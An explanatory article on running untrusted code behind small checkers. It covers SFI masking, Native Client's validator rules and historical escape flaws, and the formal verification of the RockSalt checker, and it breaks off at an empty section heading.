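# Running untrusted code behind small checkers: software fault isolation, Native Client, WebAssembly and eBPF

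## What does it mean to admit code through a checker?

Software fault isolation, Native Client, WebAssembly and eBPF are four designs for running untrusted code at close to full speed inside another program. Software fault isolation (SFI) began as a research technique in 1993. Native Client was Google's system for running downloaded machine code in the Chrome browser. WebAssembly is a bytecode (an instruction format for an imaginary machine) that all major browsers now run. eBPF runs small programs inside the Linux kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. In all four, a compact program called a checker inspects the untrusted code before it runs and accepts or rejects it. Native Client and WebAssembly engineers call the checker a validator, and Linux developers call it a verifier.

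The check is meant to confine code to a sandbox, which consists of a region of memory and a set of permitted calls. Confined code reads, writes and jumps only within that region, and leaves it only through those calls. The host is the browser, database or kernel that admits the code and needs protection from it. The producer is the person, compiler or AI model that supplies the code. The checker examines only the code, so the producer's identity and intentions don't affect whether the code is admitted.

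### Why a separate process can be too slow

Operating systems keep two programs apart by giving each its own process with its own address space (the range of memory addresses it can use). The processor's page tables stop one process from touching the other's memory. But calls between processes are slow, as Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993) explained in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*. The processor traps into the kernel, which copies the arguments, saves the registers, switches address spaces and returns to ordinary code, and all of this happens again on the way back. On a DECstation workstation, they measured 0.10 microseconds for a plain procedure call, about 205 microseconds for a one-byte round trip between two processes, and 1.11 microseconds for a call into their own sandbox, which shared the host's address space.

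Processors have become much faster since then, but communication between processes is still much slower than between sandboxes in one address space. In *Lightweight Fault Isolation*, Yedidia (2024) passed a single byte back and forth on an Apple M1 laptop, which took 1,504 nanoseconds between Linux processes and 46 nanoseconds between two sandboxes.

None of this matters if the two sides rarely talk. In POSTGRES, a database that let users define their own data types in C, they talked constantly. One benchmark query called user-supplied polygon code about 1.4 million times. Wahbe and colleagues measured a 5.7% slowdown for that query under SFI and estimated 31.9% for separate processes. They also gave a formula for when the trade pays. Let *t_c* be the share of running time that goes on crossings, *t_d* the share spent in untrusted code, *h* the slowdown of that code once confined, and *r*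 the software crossing time as a fraction of the hardware one. The saving is

(1 − *r*) · *t_c* − *h* · *t_d*

With the average *h* of 4.3%, a program that spends 10% of its time crossing and the other 90% in untrusted code breaks even when 1 − *r* is 0.043 × 0.9 / 0.1, or about 0.39. The software crossing therefore has to be only 39% quicker than the ordinary route between processes, and on the DECstation it was more than 99% quicker. A program that almost never crosses gains almost nothing and still incurs the overhead *h*, so a separate process is the better choice for it.

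### From producer to execution

Suppose a browser needs to run machine code from a website. The website's operator compiles the program with a sandbox compiler that adds guards, which are instructions that force an address into the sandbox, or test it, before the program uses it. The browser passes the finished binary to the checker, which reads the instructions and looks for any that break the sandbox's rules. If the checker finds even one, the browser refuses the program.

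If the checker accepts a program, trusted code called the runtime loads it and handles its calls to the host. A sandboxed program cannot open a file itself, so it calls the runtime, which examines the request and may refuse it. For example, the runtime in Yedidia's system, Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), can block access to whole directories.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for confinement to hold. Here it consists of the checker, the runtime, and the processor and operating system under them. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (Sotoudeh and Yedidia, 2025) explains that a faulty checker may accept code that reads the host's memory, and that a faulty runtime may carry out an operation it should have rejected.

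The compiler does not have to be trusted. If a compiler bug drops a guard, the checker rejects the program and it does not load. Yedidia puts LLVM, the toolkit behind many production compilers, at over two million lines, with hundreds of known bugs that generate wrong code, while the core of the LFI checker is 300 lines. The 300 lines somewhat understate the trusted code because they leave out the external disassembler that decodes the instructions, and a decoding error could undermine the check as surely as an error in the core.

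### How software fault isolation works

In *Principles and Implementation Techniques of Software-Based Fault Isolation*, Tan (2017) states that every read and write by sandboxed code must fall inside a data region, and every jump must land inside a separate code region or on one of a fixed set of safe outside addresses. Because no write can reach the code region, the program cannot rewrite itself after passing the check.

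The obvious guard compares each address with the two ends of the region, which is slow. Wahbe and colleagues instead aligned each region so that all its addresses begin with the same bits, and then overwrote those bits in any address the program was about to use. Consider a sandbox of 16 MiB that starts at 0x21000000. Sixteen MiB is 2^24 bytes, so the last six hexadecimal digits of an address give a position within the sandbox and the first two, 21, identify the sandbox itself. Now a bug, or an attacker, produces a pointer to 0x7F123456, which belongs to the host. Two guard instructions run before the write:

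```
stray pointer        0x7F123456
AND with 0x00FFFFFF  0x00123456
OR  with 0x21000000  0x21123456
```

The write overwrites whatever the program kept at 0x21123456. The program may crash or compute wrong results, but the host's memory is untouched. A pointer that was already inside the sandbox, say 0x21ABCDEF, is unchanged by both steps, so a correct program behaves as before. Tan (2012) says in *Binary-Level Software Security* that it doesn't matter if the guards change what a faulty program does. The drawback is that masking never reports the bad write. Wahbe and colleagues also built a version that compares the upper bits and stops the program on a mismatch, which helps with debugging but needs four instructions instead of two.

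Hostile code has an obvious reply, which is to jump straight to the write and skip the guard. The 1993 design meets this with dedicated registers, storage slots in the processor that only the guards may change. Every write whose address the checker cannot confirm in advance must take that address from a dedicated register. Code that jumps past the guard then finds a legal address left over from earlier, and code that lands between the AND and the OR merely repeats an OR that has no effect. The checker's job becomes small. It finds each place where an instruction changes a dedicated register, confirms that the register holds a valid address again before control can go elsewhere, and rejects the program if it cannot confirm this. It needs no account of what the program computes. (The method takes five registers out of use, which is affordable on a processor with 32. Native Client had to work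 on x86 chips with far fewer and restricted where jumps may land.)

Legitimate exits go through a jump table, a list of jumps to approved entry points. The table sits in the code region, where the program cannot alter it. System calls, which are requests to the operating system, take the same route to trusted code that decides whether to allow them.

Wahbe and colleagues did not guard reads by default. Guarding writes and jumps added an average overhead of 4.3% on the DECstation, and guarding reads as well raised it to 21.8%. Without read guards, a module cannot corrupt the host but can read its secrets, which may be tolerable for a buggy plug-in but not for a hostile one. Developers still have this choice today. LLVM's documentation describes a Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI) mode that guards reads by default but has a switch to turn those guards off. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based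 Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025) examines the SFI now used in V8, Google's JavaScript engine, and a talk abstract by Yedidia (2026), *Lightweight Fault Isolation*, reports a plan to deploy LFI in Android's media software.

### Why a checker must reject some safe programs

No checker can accept every safe program and reject every unsafe one, for programs in general. If P is any program that stays inside its sandbox, adding a final instruction that writes to the host's memory produces a program that is unsafe exactly when P finishes. A perfect checker could therefore tell whether any such P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this, which makes the question undecidable. A real sandbox has finite memory, so a checker could in principle try every possible state, but 16 MiB of memory has 2^134,217,728 states, too many to try in practice.

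So a checker has to make some errors, and its designer chooses which kind. A checker is sound if it makes no false acceptances, meaning that it never accepts a program that can break confinement. A false rejection occurs when the checker rejects a safe program because it cannot establish that the program is safe. Sotoudeh and Yedidia describe the LFI checker as sound but incomplete, meaning that it rejects some safe programs so that it never accepts an unsafe one.

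False rejections matter less when the producer can easily repair the program. For example, a program might take a number, keep its remainder after division by 1,000, add 0x21000000 and write to that address. The write always lands in the sandbox, but an SFI checker rejects it because it lacks a mask. A compiler can add masks mechanically to almost any program, which is why SFI can use a checker that does so little reasoning. The eBPF verifier instead tries to work out what values an address could hold, so it can accept the same kind of write without a guard. However, *Comparing Security in eBPF and WebAssembly* (Dejaeghere, Gbadamosi and colleagues, 2023) notes that the verifier may reject safe programs when there are too many paths to analyse. The programmer has no equally mechanical fix for those rejections.

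### Letting the producer do the proving

In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed proof-carrying code, in which the producer sends machine code together with a formal proof that the code is safe. The proof may take ingenuity to find, but checking it is mechanical because each line must follow from earlier lines by a listed rule.

The host first publishes a safety policy, which consists of a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula stating that all its memory accesses are allowed, the axioms for proving such formulas, and a description of what will be true when the program starts. The producer computes the formula for its program, proves it, and sends the code and proof together. The host then recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks that the proof fits. Tampering with the code normally changes the formula, which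 makes the proof fail. If the proof still fits, the altered code is safe too.

Such a policy can include rules that masking cannot enforce. In one example from Necula and Lee, each entry in a kernel table has a tag word and a data word, and a user's code may write the data only when the tag is not zero. Masking can confine a write to a region, but it cannot make the write depend on a tag. Necula and Lee's system proved a seven-instruction program safe under this rule, and the host checked the proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

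The main trial used four packet filters, small routines that decide which network packets an application receives. Generating a proof took 5 to 10 seconds when the prover needed no help. Checking one took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds, and the proof-checking program was about five pages of C. The filters ran about 25% faster than SFI versions because they had no guards to execute. Each proof is checked only once, but a filter has to process many packets before its faster speed makes up for the time spent checking. For a filter that picked out packets bound for a given TCP port, the SFI version took less total time until 28,000 packets had been processed, roughly half a minute of traffic on the test network.

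The producer must now deal with undecidability, because the producer has to find the proof. None of the four filters contained a loop, and when Necula and Lee tried a checksum routine that did, they had to write the loop invariant (a statement that stays true on every pass) by hand. They called automating proofs one of the most serious obstacles to practical use. Where a proof is difficult, the producer can insert a run-time check, which simplifies the proof but slows the program. SFI takes this approach almost to its limit, with so many guards in the code that very little is left to prove.

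### The four designs compared

The designs differ in what reaches the checker and in what happens to it afterwards.

| Design | What the checker inspects | When guards are added | Compiler the host must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault isolation (1993) | Machine code | Before the check, by the producer's compiler | None |
| Native Client | Machine code | Before the check, by the producer's compiler; on 32-bit x86, hardware confines reads and writes | None |
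| WebAssembly | Bytecode | After the check, by the host's compiler | The one that turns bytecode into machine code |
| eBPF | Bytecode | Mostly never; the checker establishes safety by analysis | The kernel's just-in-time compiler |

A just-in-time compiler turns bytecode into machine code when the program is loaded or run. The last row includes one, and the WebAssembly row includes the host's compiler. In both cases, the processor runs machine code that the checker did not check, so an error in translation can make a program unsafe even if the check was correct.

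### What confinement does not promise

Confinement limits what code can reach, but it doesn't ensure that the code's results are correct or useful. A confined image decoder can return the wrong picture without breaking any rule the checker enforces. Sotoudeh and Yedidia likewise note that an LFI program may read or write past the end of its arrays any number of times, as long as it stays inside its own 4 GiB.

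Checkers also differ in how much misbehaviour they stop beyond the minimum. Dejaeghere and colleagues wrote small C programs with textbook faults and compiled them for both eBPF and WebAssembly. The eBPF verifier rejected a program that overflowed a buffer, one that read past the end of a buffer, and one that looped forever. Wasmtime, a widely used WebAssembly runtime, ran the first two to completion and hung on the third, but none of the three gained access to the host's memory.

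## How did Native Client check x86 machine code?

The first version of Native Client ran on 32-bit x86, the instruction set of most desktop computers in 2009. x86 is awkward for a checker because its instructions are anywhere from 1 to 15 bytes long and the processor starts decoding at whatever byte a jump lands on. A jump into the middle of one instruction can therefore run a different one, which the compiler never meant to write. Lecture notes from MIT, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Native Client* (2014), give an example five bytes long:

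```
from the first byte    25 CD 80 00 00    AND EAX, 0x000080CD
from the second byte      CD 80          INT 0x80
```

These bytes encode harmless arithmetic if the processor starts decoding at the first byte, but if it starts at the second, they encode a Linux system call, which sandboxed code must never make directly.

A checker that searched for forbidden instructions at every byte offset would probably reject too many safe programs, because ordinary instructions often contain such bytes by accident. The producer could not easily repair those programs either. McCamant and Morrisett explained in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture* (2006) that the hidden instructions depend on the exact encoding of the intended ones, and that most changes to a hidden instruction would garble the intended one. This problem did not arise in the 1993 design of Wahbe and colleagues because it ran on processors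 whose instructions were all four bytes long and aligned.

### PittSFIeld's aligned chunks

McCamant and Morrisett's tool, PittSFIeld, aligns x86 code, which the processor does not require. It divides the code into 16-byte chunks and inserts no-ops (instructions that do nothing) so that no instruction crosses from one chunk into the next. Before each jump to a computed address, a guard clears the lowest four bits of that address, so the jump can land only at the start of a chunk. No jump can reach the hidden instructions that remain in the bytes.

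Chunks also stop hostile code from jumping past a guard. PittSFIeld puts each guard in the same chunk as the instruction it protects. Jumps can land only at the start of a chunk, so they can't reach the instruction without running the guard first. Wahbe and colleagues had needed five dedicated registers for this protection, and 32-bit x86 has only eight general registers. PittSFIeld needs one scratch register, which the program can use for other things between guards.

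McCamant and Morrisett also cut the guard from two instructions to one by choosing convenient addresses. The data region starts at 0x20000000, and the 16 MiB starting at address zero stay unused. A single AND with 0x20FFFFFF turns the stray pointer 0x7F123456 into 0x20123456, which is in the data region. Some other stray pointers end up in the unused region, where they are harmless.

A separate checker, which McCamant and Morrisett call a verifier, inspects the result. Their prototype was about 500 lines long, not counting its disassembler, and they supported the method with a machine-checked proof. They had reason to keep the compiler out of the trusted computing base. Two earlier x86 systems, MiSFIT and a version of SASI, had relied on the C compiler to keep the stack pointer inside the sandbox, and McCamant and Morrisett showed that a short C program could defeat both.

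### Native Client's rules

*Native Client* (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009) adopted the alignment idea with 32-byte blocks, which Google's engineers later called bundles. It listed seven rules for a program's code, each of which blocks a particular way to escape the sandbox.

The code must be read-only once it is in memory. Otherwise a program could pass the check and then overwrite its own instructions with system calls.

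A single pass of disassembly from the start of the code must find every instruction the program can run. The validator decodes one instruction, moves forward by its length and decodes the next. If a program could mix data into its code, the validator might decode the data as instructions and then start decoding the real instructions at the wrong byte.

No instruction may cross a 32-byte boundary. If one did, an address divisible by 32 would fall in the middle of it, and a computed jump to that address would run code that the checker had not checked.

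A direct jump, whose destination is written into the instruction, must go to an instruction that the disassembly found. Without this rule, a program could jump to the second byte of the AND instruction in the MIT example.

An indirect jump takes its destination from a register while the program runs, as happens when C code calls a function through a pointer. The validator cannot know this destination in advance, so it insists on a fixed pair of instructions:

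```
AND EAX, 0xFFFFFFE0
JMP EAX
```

The AND clears the lowest five bits of the address, which leaves a multiple of 32. Rohlf, in *Google Native Client*, a review that the security firm LeafSR published in 2012, works through a call to 0x0100057A:

```
destination        0x0100057A    last byte 0111 1010
AND 0xFFFFFFE0     0x01000560    last byte 0110 0000
```

The call goes to 0x01000560, the start of a bundle, where the validator has already found an instruction. Without the mask, the program could have jumped to any byte of its code. The mask and the call count as one instruction under the bundle rule, so they always share a bundle and no computed jump can land between them. The validator also rejects any direct jump to the call.

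A function return is also a jump to a computed address, so its target is masked too. The compiler therefore places every call at the end of a bundle, so that the function returns to the start of the next one. In Rohlf's example, the masked call fills the last five bytes of its bundle, and the function returns to 0x01000580, where the next bundle starts. If a call sat in the middle of a bundle, the mask would change the return address and the program would resume in the wrong place.

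The last two rules concern layout. Addresses must count from zero, with the program's own code starting at 64 KB, and the producer must fill the rest of the last 4 KB page of code with at least one halt instruction. Counting from zero lets a single short AND do the masking. Yee and colleagues report that the whole jump sequence takes five bytes, compared with 14 for the usual version with an AND and an OR. The hardware limit on code falls at the end of a page, so without the padding a program could run past its checked code into whatever bytes filled the rest of the page. The halt instruction makes the system terminate the program instead.

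The validator also forbade certain instructions, including system calls and the ordinary x86 return, RET, which reads its destination from the stack. Another thread could change that address after the guard had masked it and before RET used it. PittSFIeld did mask return addresses on the stack, for speed, but McCamant and Morrisett warned that this was safe only with a single thread. Native Client supported threads, so its compiler moved the return address into a register, masked it there and jumped to it. For similar reasons, a program could not jump to or call an address taken directly from memory.

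### The validator and its proof

Two passes are enough to check these rules. This is a simplified version of the algorithm that Yee and colleagues published:

```
targets = empty set
ip = start of code

while ip is inside the code:
    decode the instruction at ip
    if it is on the forbidden list: reject
    if it crosses a 32-byte boundary: reject
    if it is an indirect jump or call:
        if no mask comes just before it in the same bundle: reject
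    else:
        add ip to targets
    ip = ip + length of the instruction

for each direct jump or call:
    if its destination is not in targets: reject

accept
```

An indirect jump never enters the set of targets, which is how the validator stops direct jumps from skipping the mask.

The original validator had fewer than 600 C statements, including its instruction decoder. It compiled to about 6,000 bytes, of which 3,400 were the checking logic and 1,700 the decoder. It checked about 30 MB of code per second, so checking a program took much less time than downloading it. Google changed fewer than 1,000 lines of the GNU compiler and its companion tools so that they produced code that obeyed the rules, and none of those lines had to be trusted.

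Yee and colleagues proved on paper that an accepted program can only ever run instructions that the validator has seen. Suppose the program is at such an instruction. There are three ways to get to the next one:

- It may simply continue to the following instruction, which the validator decoded next in its first pass.
- It may take a direct jump, whose destination the validator checked in its second pass.
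- It may take an indirect jump, which the mask sends to a multiple of 32. No instruction crosses such an address, so one must begin there, and the first pass found it.

In every case the program arrives at another instruction that the validator has seen, and the argument starts again from there.

The proof assumes that the decoder gets every instruction's length right, that the validator is right about what each instruction does, and that the code in memory does not change after the validator reads it. Rowhammer, a hardware fault that flips bits in memory chips, can break the last assumption. Yee and colleagues limited the proof to jumps that the program itself makes, so it does not cover exceptions, where a fault such as an invalid memory access makes the operating system take control.

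Native Client's developers tested the decoder with random instructions, an exhaustive list of valid instructions and randomly altered programs. Early tests exposed critical defects in the validator. Testing also showed that some combinations of prefix bytes, which modify the instruction that follows, could hang the processor until someone switched it off and on again. The developers then made the validator reject all prefixes except those with a known use.

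### How segments bounded data access

The seven rules don't cover ordinary reads and writes. On 32-bit x86, Native Client restricted those using segmentation, an old feature of the processor. A segment is a range of memory with a base and a size, and the processor compares every access with a segment's limits. Most operating systems make every segment cover all of memory, so the comparison has no effect.

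Native Client's runtime instead gave each program a 256 MB region and set the data segments to cover only that region. The code segment ended where the program's code ended. Any access beyond these limits caused a fault. The program's reads and writes therefore needed no guards, and to keep them confined, the validator only had to reject instructions that could change the segments.

The program still needed a way to call the runtime. The runtime placed short pieces of trusted code, called trampolines, in the first 64 KB of the region, which could contain instructions that the validator forbade elsewhere. Each trampoline restored the ordinary segments and passed control to the runtime. Because the program's computed jumps landed only on multiples of 32, it could enter a trampoline only at its beginning. The runtime then switched to a stack outside the region, where the program's other threads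 could not tamper with it. A similar piece of code returned control to the sandbox, and a halt instruction at its entry point stopped the program from using it.

Linux and Windows used the program's stack to report exceptions, but Native Client's altered segments made the stack look invalid, so the operating system killed the process when a fault occurred. Native Client therefore ran every program in its own process, even though the technique was meant to avoid separate processes. The runtime shared that process, and the sandbox separated it from the program. Yee and colleagues thought this gave better protection than a process boundary alone, because operating systems have bugs and a confined program cannot make system calls to exploit them. They had also developed a second, outer sandbox, which checked system calls at the process boundary in case the inner one failed.

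### The 64-bit and ARM versions

In 64-bit mode, x86 processors no longer enforce segment limits, and ARM processors never had segments. *Adapting Software Fault Isolation to Contemporary CPU Architectures* (Sehr, Muth and colleagues, 2010) described replacements for segments on both architectures.

The 64-bit x86 version gives a program 4 GB of memory and reserves one register, R15, to hold the address where that memory begins. The program can read R15 but not change it. The guard takes advantage of a quirk of the processor: an instruction that writes to the lower 32 bits of a register also sets the upper 32 bits to zero. Google's design notes show a guarded write that uses it:

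```
MOV EAX, EAX           clears the upper half of RAX
MOV [R15 + RAX], 256   writes at R15 plus what is left
```

The first instruction clears the upper 32 bits of RAX, although it looks as if it does nothing. If R15 holds 0xB00000000 (44 GB) and RAX holds the stray pointer 0x7F0012345678, the instruction reduces RAX to 0x12345678, and the write goes to 0xB12345678, inside the program's 4 GB.

Many x86 instructions compute more complicated addresses, which can combine a base register, an index multiplied by up to 8, and a constant. Masking every such result would be slow, so the runtime leaves 40 GB on either side of the region unmapped, and any access there causes a fault. The base lies less than 4 GB from the start of the region, the index adds less than 32 GB, and the constant adds less than 2 GB. The address is therefore less than 38 GB from the start, within the unmapped memory's limit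 of 44 GB. The stack pointer and frame pointer can also serve as bases, so any instruction that could take either of them out of range needs a guard.

On 32-bit ARM, the program gets the lowest 1 GB of the address space. Addresses in that range have zeros in their top two bits, so one instruction that clears those bits forces any address into the range. ARM can also make a write conditional. Sehr and colleagues preferred a version in which one instruction tests the top two bits and the write happens only if both are zero. This avoided a delay on some chips.

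ARM instructions in the mode that Native Client allowed are all four bytes long, so they cannot overlap. The ARM version still uses bundles, which are 16 bytes long, to keep each guard with the instruction it protects. Bundles also let ARM programs keep constants among their code, as ARM compilers normally do. According to Google's *ARM 32-bit Sandbox*, a bundle of constants must begin with a special breakpoint instruction, which stops any program that tries to run it, and the validator rejects direct jumps into the rest of the bundle. The ARM validator was under 500 lines long, not counting a table that describes the instruction set.

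| | 32-bit x86 | 64-bit x86 | 32-bit ARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for the program | 256 MB, later 1 GB | 4 GB | 1 GB |
| What confines writes | Segments | Reserved base register and unmapped memory | Mask or test, with small unmapped areas at each end |
| Bundle size | 32 bytes | 32 bytes | 16 bytes |
| Usual result of a stray write | Fault | Lands elsewhere in the sandbox | Nothing |

Neither of the 2010 versions confined reads. Sehr and colleagues considered this acceptable because the browser kept its secrets, such as cookies, in a different process. However, according to Google's design notes, a sandbox without guards on reads protects integrity but not necessarily confidentiality, depending on what else is in the same address space. Google's documentation for the finished systems restricts reads too. On ARM, loads need guards just as stores do, and *NaCl SFI model on x86-64 systems*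 requires both reads and writes to start from one of four controlled registers.

### Errors in the validator

Google invited outsiders to attack Native Client in a contest that ran from 25 February to 5 May 2009. More than 600 people entered, and Google's *Security Contest Archive* lists 20 issues from the five winning teams. Rohlf's 2012 review covers some of these and adds flaws found before and after the contest. Rohlf had been on the team that came second and had audited part of Native Client for Google in 2011, but Google neither paid for nor endorsed the review.

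In 2008, before the contest, Alex Radocea became the first outsider to report a flaw. The validator accepted a masked call that took its destination from memory. The guard masked the address of the memory location, but the processor jumped to the unmasked value stored there. The rules in the 2009 paper prevent this by banning such calls.

Mark Dowd and Ben Hawkes, who won the contest, found an error in instruction decoding. Hawkes (2009) explained in *Exploiting Native Client* that the validator checked for dangerous prefix bytes on jumps with one-byte operation codes, but not on conditional jumps with two-byte codes. A prefix could change where such a jump went, so an accepted program could leave its sandbox.

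A later flaw, which affected only 64-bit x86, involved BSF, an instruction that finds the lowest 1 bit in a value. The validator treated BSF like other 32-bit instructions, which clear the upper half of the register that receives the result. When the input is zero, BSF may leave that register unchanged, so an address that the validator accepted as masked could still point anywhere.

In all three cases the rules were sound, but the validator was wrong about what an instruction did. Each error broke an assumption behind the proof on paper, so checking the proof more carefully would not have revealed it. The abstract of *Rocksalt*, a later checker with a machine-checked proof, says that on x86 "it is all too easy to get the details of the analysis wrong".

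The BSF flaw also helps explain why Rohlf rated the 32-bit x86 sandbox above the 64-bit one. The 32-bit sandbox uses segments, so the processor compares each address with the limits, and a wrong assumption in the validator about the upper half of a register does no damage. The 64-bit sandbox lacks that check, so the safety of a write can depend on the validator modelling exactly how dozens of instructions treat their registers.

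### Errors in the runtime and browser interfaces

Some flaws let a program escape even when the validator had decoded every instruction correctly. The x86 direction flag determines whether certain copying instructions move forwards or backwards through memory. Sandboxed code could set this flag, and the runtime did not clear it on entry, so the runtime could copy data in the wrong direction and corrupt its own memory. Hawkes classed this as a validator flaw, but the flaw was at least as much in the runtime, which relied on a setting that untrusted code controlled.

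Dowd and Hawkes also found that the runtime's memory calls let a program remove its checked code and put unchecked code in the same place. This broke the read-only rule, which the validator could not enforce because it ran only once, before the program started. Google fixed the flaw by making the runtime check the arguments of those calls.

The proof did not cover exceptions, and their handling on 64-bit Windows 7 created a security flaw. When a program faulted, Windows ran its own fault-handling code on the program's stack, and that code used ordinary RET instructions. Another thread could change the return addresses on that stack, so an attacker could choose where the fault handler returned. A less serious flaw in the 64-bit version let a program read the trampoline code and learn where the runtime was in memory. This did not break the sandbox, but it would have helped someone exploit another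 flaw.

The browser interfaces handled drawing, sound, files and network requests for sandboxed programs. In the contest, Dowd and Hawkes found an arithmetic overflow in these interfaces and a case where the browser treated one type of object as another. Rohlf's team found that the browser could use a table of function addresses before filling it in, and could delete the same object twice.

In a three-week audit in 2011, Rohlf found ten more flaws in these interfaces and the code behind them. Four came from calculating a buffer's size with arithmetic that could overflow, and three from trusting a length that the untrusted program supplied. The other three flaws were that the browser used a communication channel after closing it, let a program insert extra headers into a web request, and accepted file paths that could lead outside their directory. Such bugs are common in large C and C++ programs,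 and checking machine code does not prevent them.

At a Google hacking competition in 2012, an entrant known as PinkyPie used Native Client as one step in a successful attack on Chrome. Chrome loaded a Native Client program from a location it should not have allowed, and the program sent data that caused an arithmetic overflow in Chrome's graphics process. The program attacked the browser through calls it was allowed to make. As Rohlf describes the attack, it did not depend on any flaw in the validator.

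Rohlf concluded that flaws were more likely in the trusted parts that handle untrusted data than in the inner sandbox, except in the 64-bit x86 version. The counts are weak evidence for this because the 2011 audit examined the browser interfaces, not the validator. The difference in size is better evidence. The runtime offered fewer than 40 calls, few enough to audit thoroughly, while the browser interfaces were already large and grew with each release.

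Google's *Native Client Security Contest* (2009), which announced the winners, reported that participants had found implementation errors but no fundamental flaw in the design. Dave Aitel, who ran the security company Immunity, stated his objection in the title of a mailing-list post the same day, *The inability to deliver a secure implementation is an architectural flaw* (2009). Google had the better case on the validator, because its programmers could correct each known error without changing the design. Aitel's objection is stronger against the browser interfaces, because each service a browser offers to sandboxed programs adds code in which a mistake can let them out.

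## Can the checker itself be proved correct?

Native Client's proof on paper assumed that the validator was right about what each x86 instruction does. Formal verification goes further by producing a machine-checked proof that a program has a stated property under a stated model. If the model describes the processor, the proof must cover every instruction the checker accepts. Morrisett, Tan and colleagues verified a checker for 32-bit x86 in this way in 2012, and Sotoudeh and Yedidia verified the Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI) checker for 64-bit ARM in 2025.

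### RockSalt's pattern tables

Google's validator decoded instructions and enforced the rules in the same code, which made it hard to tell exactly which instructions and prefixes it allowed. In *Rocksalt*, Morrisett and colleagues describe a replacement that separates the two jobs. Regular expressions, a notation for patterns in sequences of symbols, define the byte sequences that a program may contain. There are three patterns:

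- a masked jump, which is a mask on a register followed immediately by a jump or call through the same register;
- an ordinary instruction, such as addition, that is legal and doesn't redirect the program;
- a direct jump or call.

Software written in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, turns each pattern into a table by working out what remains of the pattern after each possible byte. If a pattern is one *c* followed by any number of *b*s, then after a *c* the remainder is any number of *b*s. Each different remainder becomes a numbered state, and the process stops when no new remainders appear. The largest table has only 61 states. To match a pattern, the checker reads a byte, looks up the next state in the table and repeats. Morrisett and colleagues proved in Coq that this construction produces correct tables.

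The indirect jump from Native Client's rules takes five bytes:

```
83 E0 E0    AND EAX, 0xFFFFFFE0
FF E0       JMP EAX
```

The masked-jump table accepts them. If the last byte were E1, the program would jump through ECX, which it has not masked. The masked-jump table would not accept the sequence, but the ordinary-instruction table would accept the AND by itself as harmless arithmetic. The checker would then reach FF E1, which no table accepts, and reject the program.

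Much like Google's validator, the checker records where each match starts. At the end, it confirms that every direct jump goes to a recorded position and that every position divisible by 32 has been recorded. For a masked jump, it records only the position of the first byte.

This logic takes about 80 lines of Coq, or just under 100 lines of C, compared with about 600 statements in Google's validator. The comparison is a little unfair because Google's code also handled floating-point instructions and identified the processor. On a generated program of about 200,000 lines, RockSalt took 0.24 seconds and Google's validator took 0.90 seconds. On small programs, their speeds did not differ measurably.

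RockSalt is fast because its checker is proved correct once, so individual programs don't need their own proofs. ARMor, an earlier verified SFI system for ARM, built a separate proof for every program, which took about 2.5 hours for a program of 300 instructions. RockSalt checks about a million instructions per second.

### What the RockSalt theorem covers

The theorem applies when RockSalt accepts a program and the runtime loads it with separate code and data segments and sets the segment registers to match. It states that the program will read and write only its data segments and run only code from its code segment, however long it runs.

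The proof follows the program one step at a time. Morrisett and colleagues call a machine state locally safe if the segment registers still have their original values, the code is still the code that RockSalt checked, and the next instruction starts where one of the tables found a match. They proved that a program in a locally safe state always returns to one within two instructions. An ordinary instruction or a direct jump takes one step. A masked jump takes two, because the checker records no separate position for the jump instruction that follows the mask. That jump then goes to a multiple of 32, which the checker has confirmed is the start of a match.

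Yee and colleagues had made much the same argument on paper, but Coq checked it for each kind of instruction, against a model of what the instruction does. No formal model existed of the x86 instructions that Native Client allowed, so Morrisett and colleagues wrote one. They copied the instruction encodings from the tables in Intel's manual and described each instruction's effect as a series of simpler operations. The model and checker took about 5,000 lines of Coq, and the proofs took another 10,000.

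Morrisett and colleagues also generated a simulator from the model and compared it with a real processor on more than 10 million executed instructions, which took about 60 hours. These tests missed a flipped bit in a rare encoding of MOV, the instruction that copies data. They found the mistake when they tried and failed to prove that no sequence of bytes could decode to two different instructions.

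### What RockSalt leaves trusted

Tan and Morrisett describe RockSalt as "(mostly) proven correct" in their 2014 slides, *Reusable Tools for Formal Modeling of Machine Code*. The main exception is the C code. Coq can generate an OCaml program, but using it would have added the OCaml compiler and its support code to the trusted computing base, so Morrisett and colleagues translated the 80 lines into C by hand. They then tested the C version against Google's validator on more than 2,000 randomly generated C programs, and the two always agreed. That is reassuring, but the proof does not cover the C version or the compiler that builds it.

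The model also left out floating-point instructions, concurrency, interrupts and page tables. Native Client programs could use threads, so the proof covers a simpler machine than the one they ran on. The proof doesn't cover the runtime either, so it could not rule out a flaw like the one Dowd and Hawkes found in the runtime's memory calls.

### Seven errors in the processor model

A proof about a model applies to a real processor only if the model is right. Tan and Morrisett suggested comparing theirs with other models of x86, and Weitz, Lyubomirsky and colleagues, in *SpaceSearch* (2017), did so with a tool called SaltShaker. The second model came from STOKE, a program that optimises x86 code, and its developers had produced most of that model by automated learning. For each instruction, SaltShaker searched all possible values of eight general registers and five flags for a case where the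 models gave different results. (Flags are single bits that record, for example, whether a result was zero.)

SaltShaker compared RockSalt's and STOKE's models on 15,255 variants of 40 instructions in under two hours. At first, the models disagreed on at least one bit for 72.7% of the variants. Weitz and colleagues traced the disagreements to seven errors in RockSalt's model and one in the code that exported STOKE's model. Both sets of developers fixed their errors.

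Five of RockSalt's seven errors produced wrong flag values. Another affected the 16-bit forms of BSF and its counterpart BSR. BSF was also the instruction behind the flaw in Native Client's 64-bit validator. The last error made several instructions use a value they had already overwritten.

None of the seven errors seems to have affected the sandbox guarantee. Weitz and colleagues judged the verified checker "likely correct", because most of the errors concerned flags and the overwriting error entered the model after the checker's release. The way the proof works supports their judgment. If a wrong flag sends a conditional jump the wrong way, the program still continues at a place the checker has approved. A wrong result from BSF can produce a bad address, but the segment limits stop the program from using it to leave the sandbox.

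However, SaltShaker did not compare memory, segment registers or the address of the next instruction, which the theorem is mostly about. Its results are therefore stronger evidence about the general quality of the model than about the sandbox.

### LFI's reserved registers

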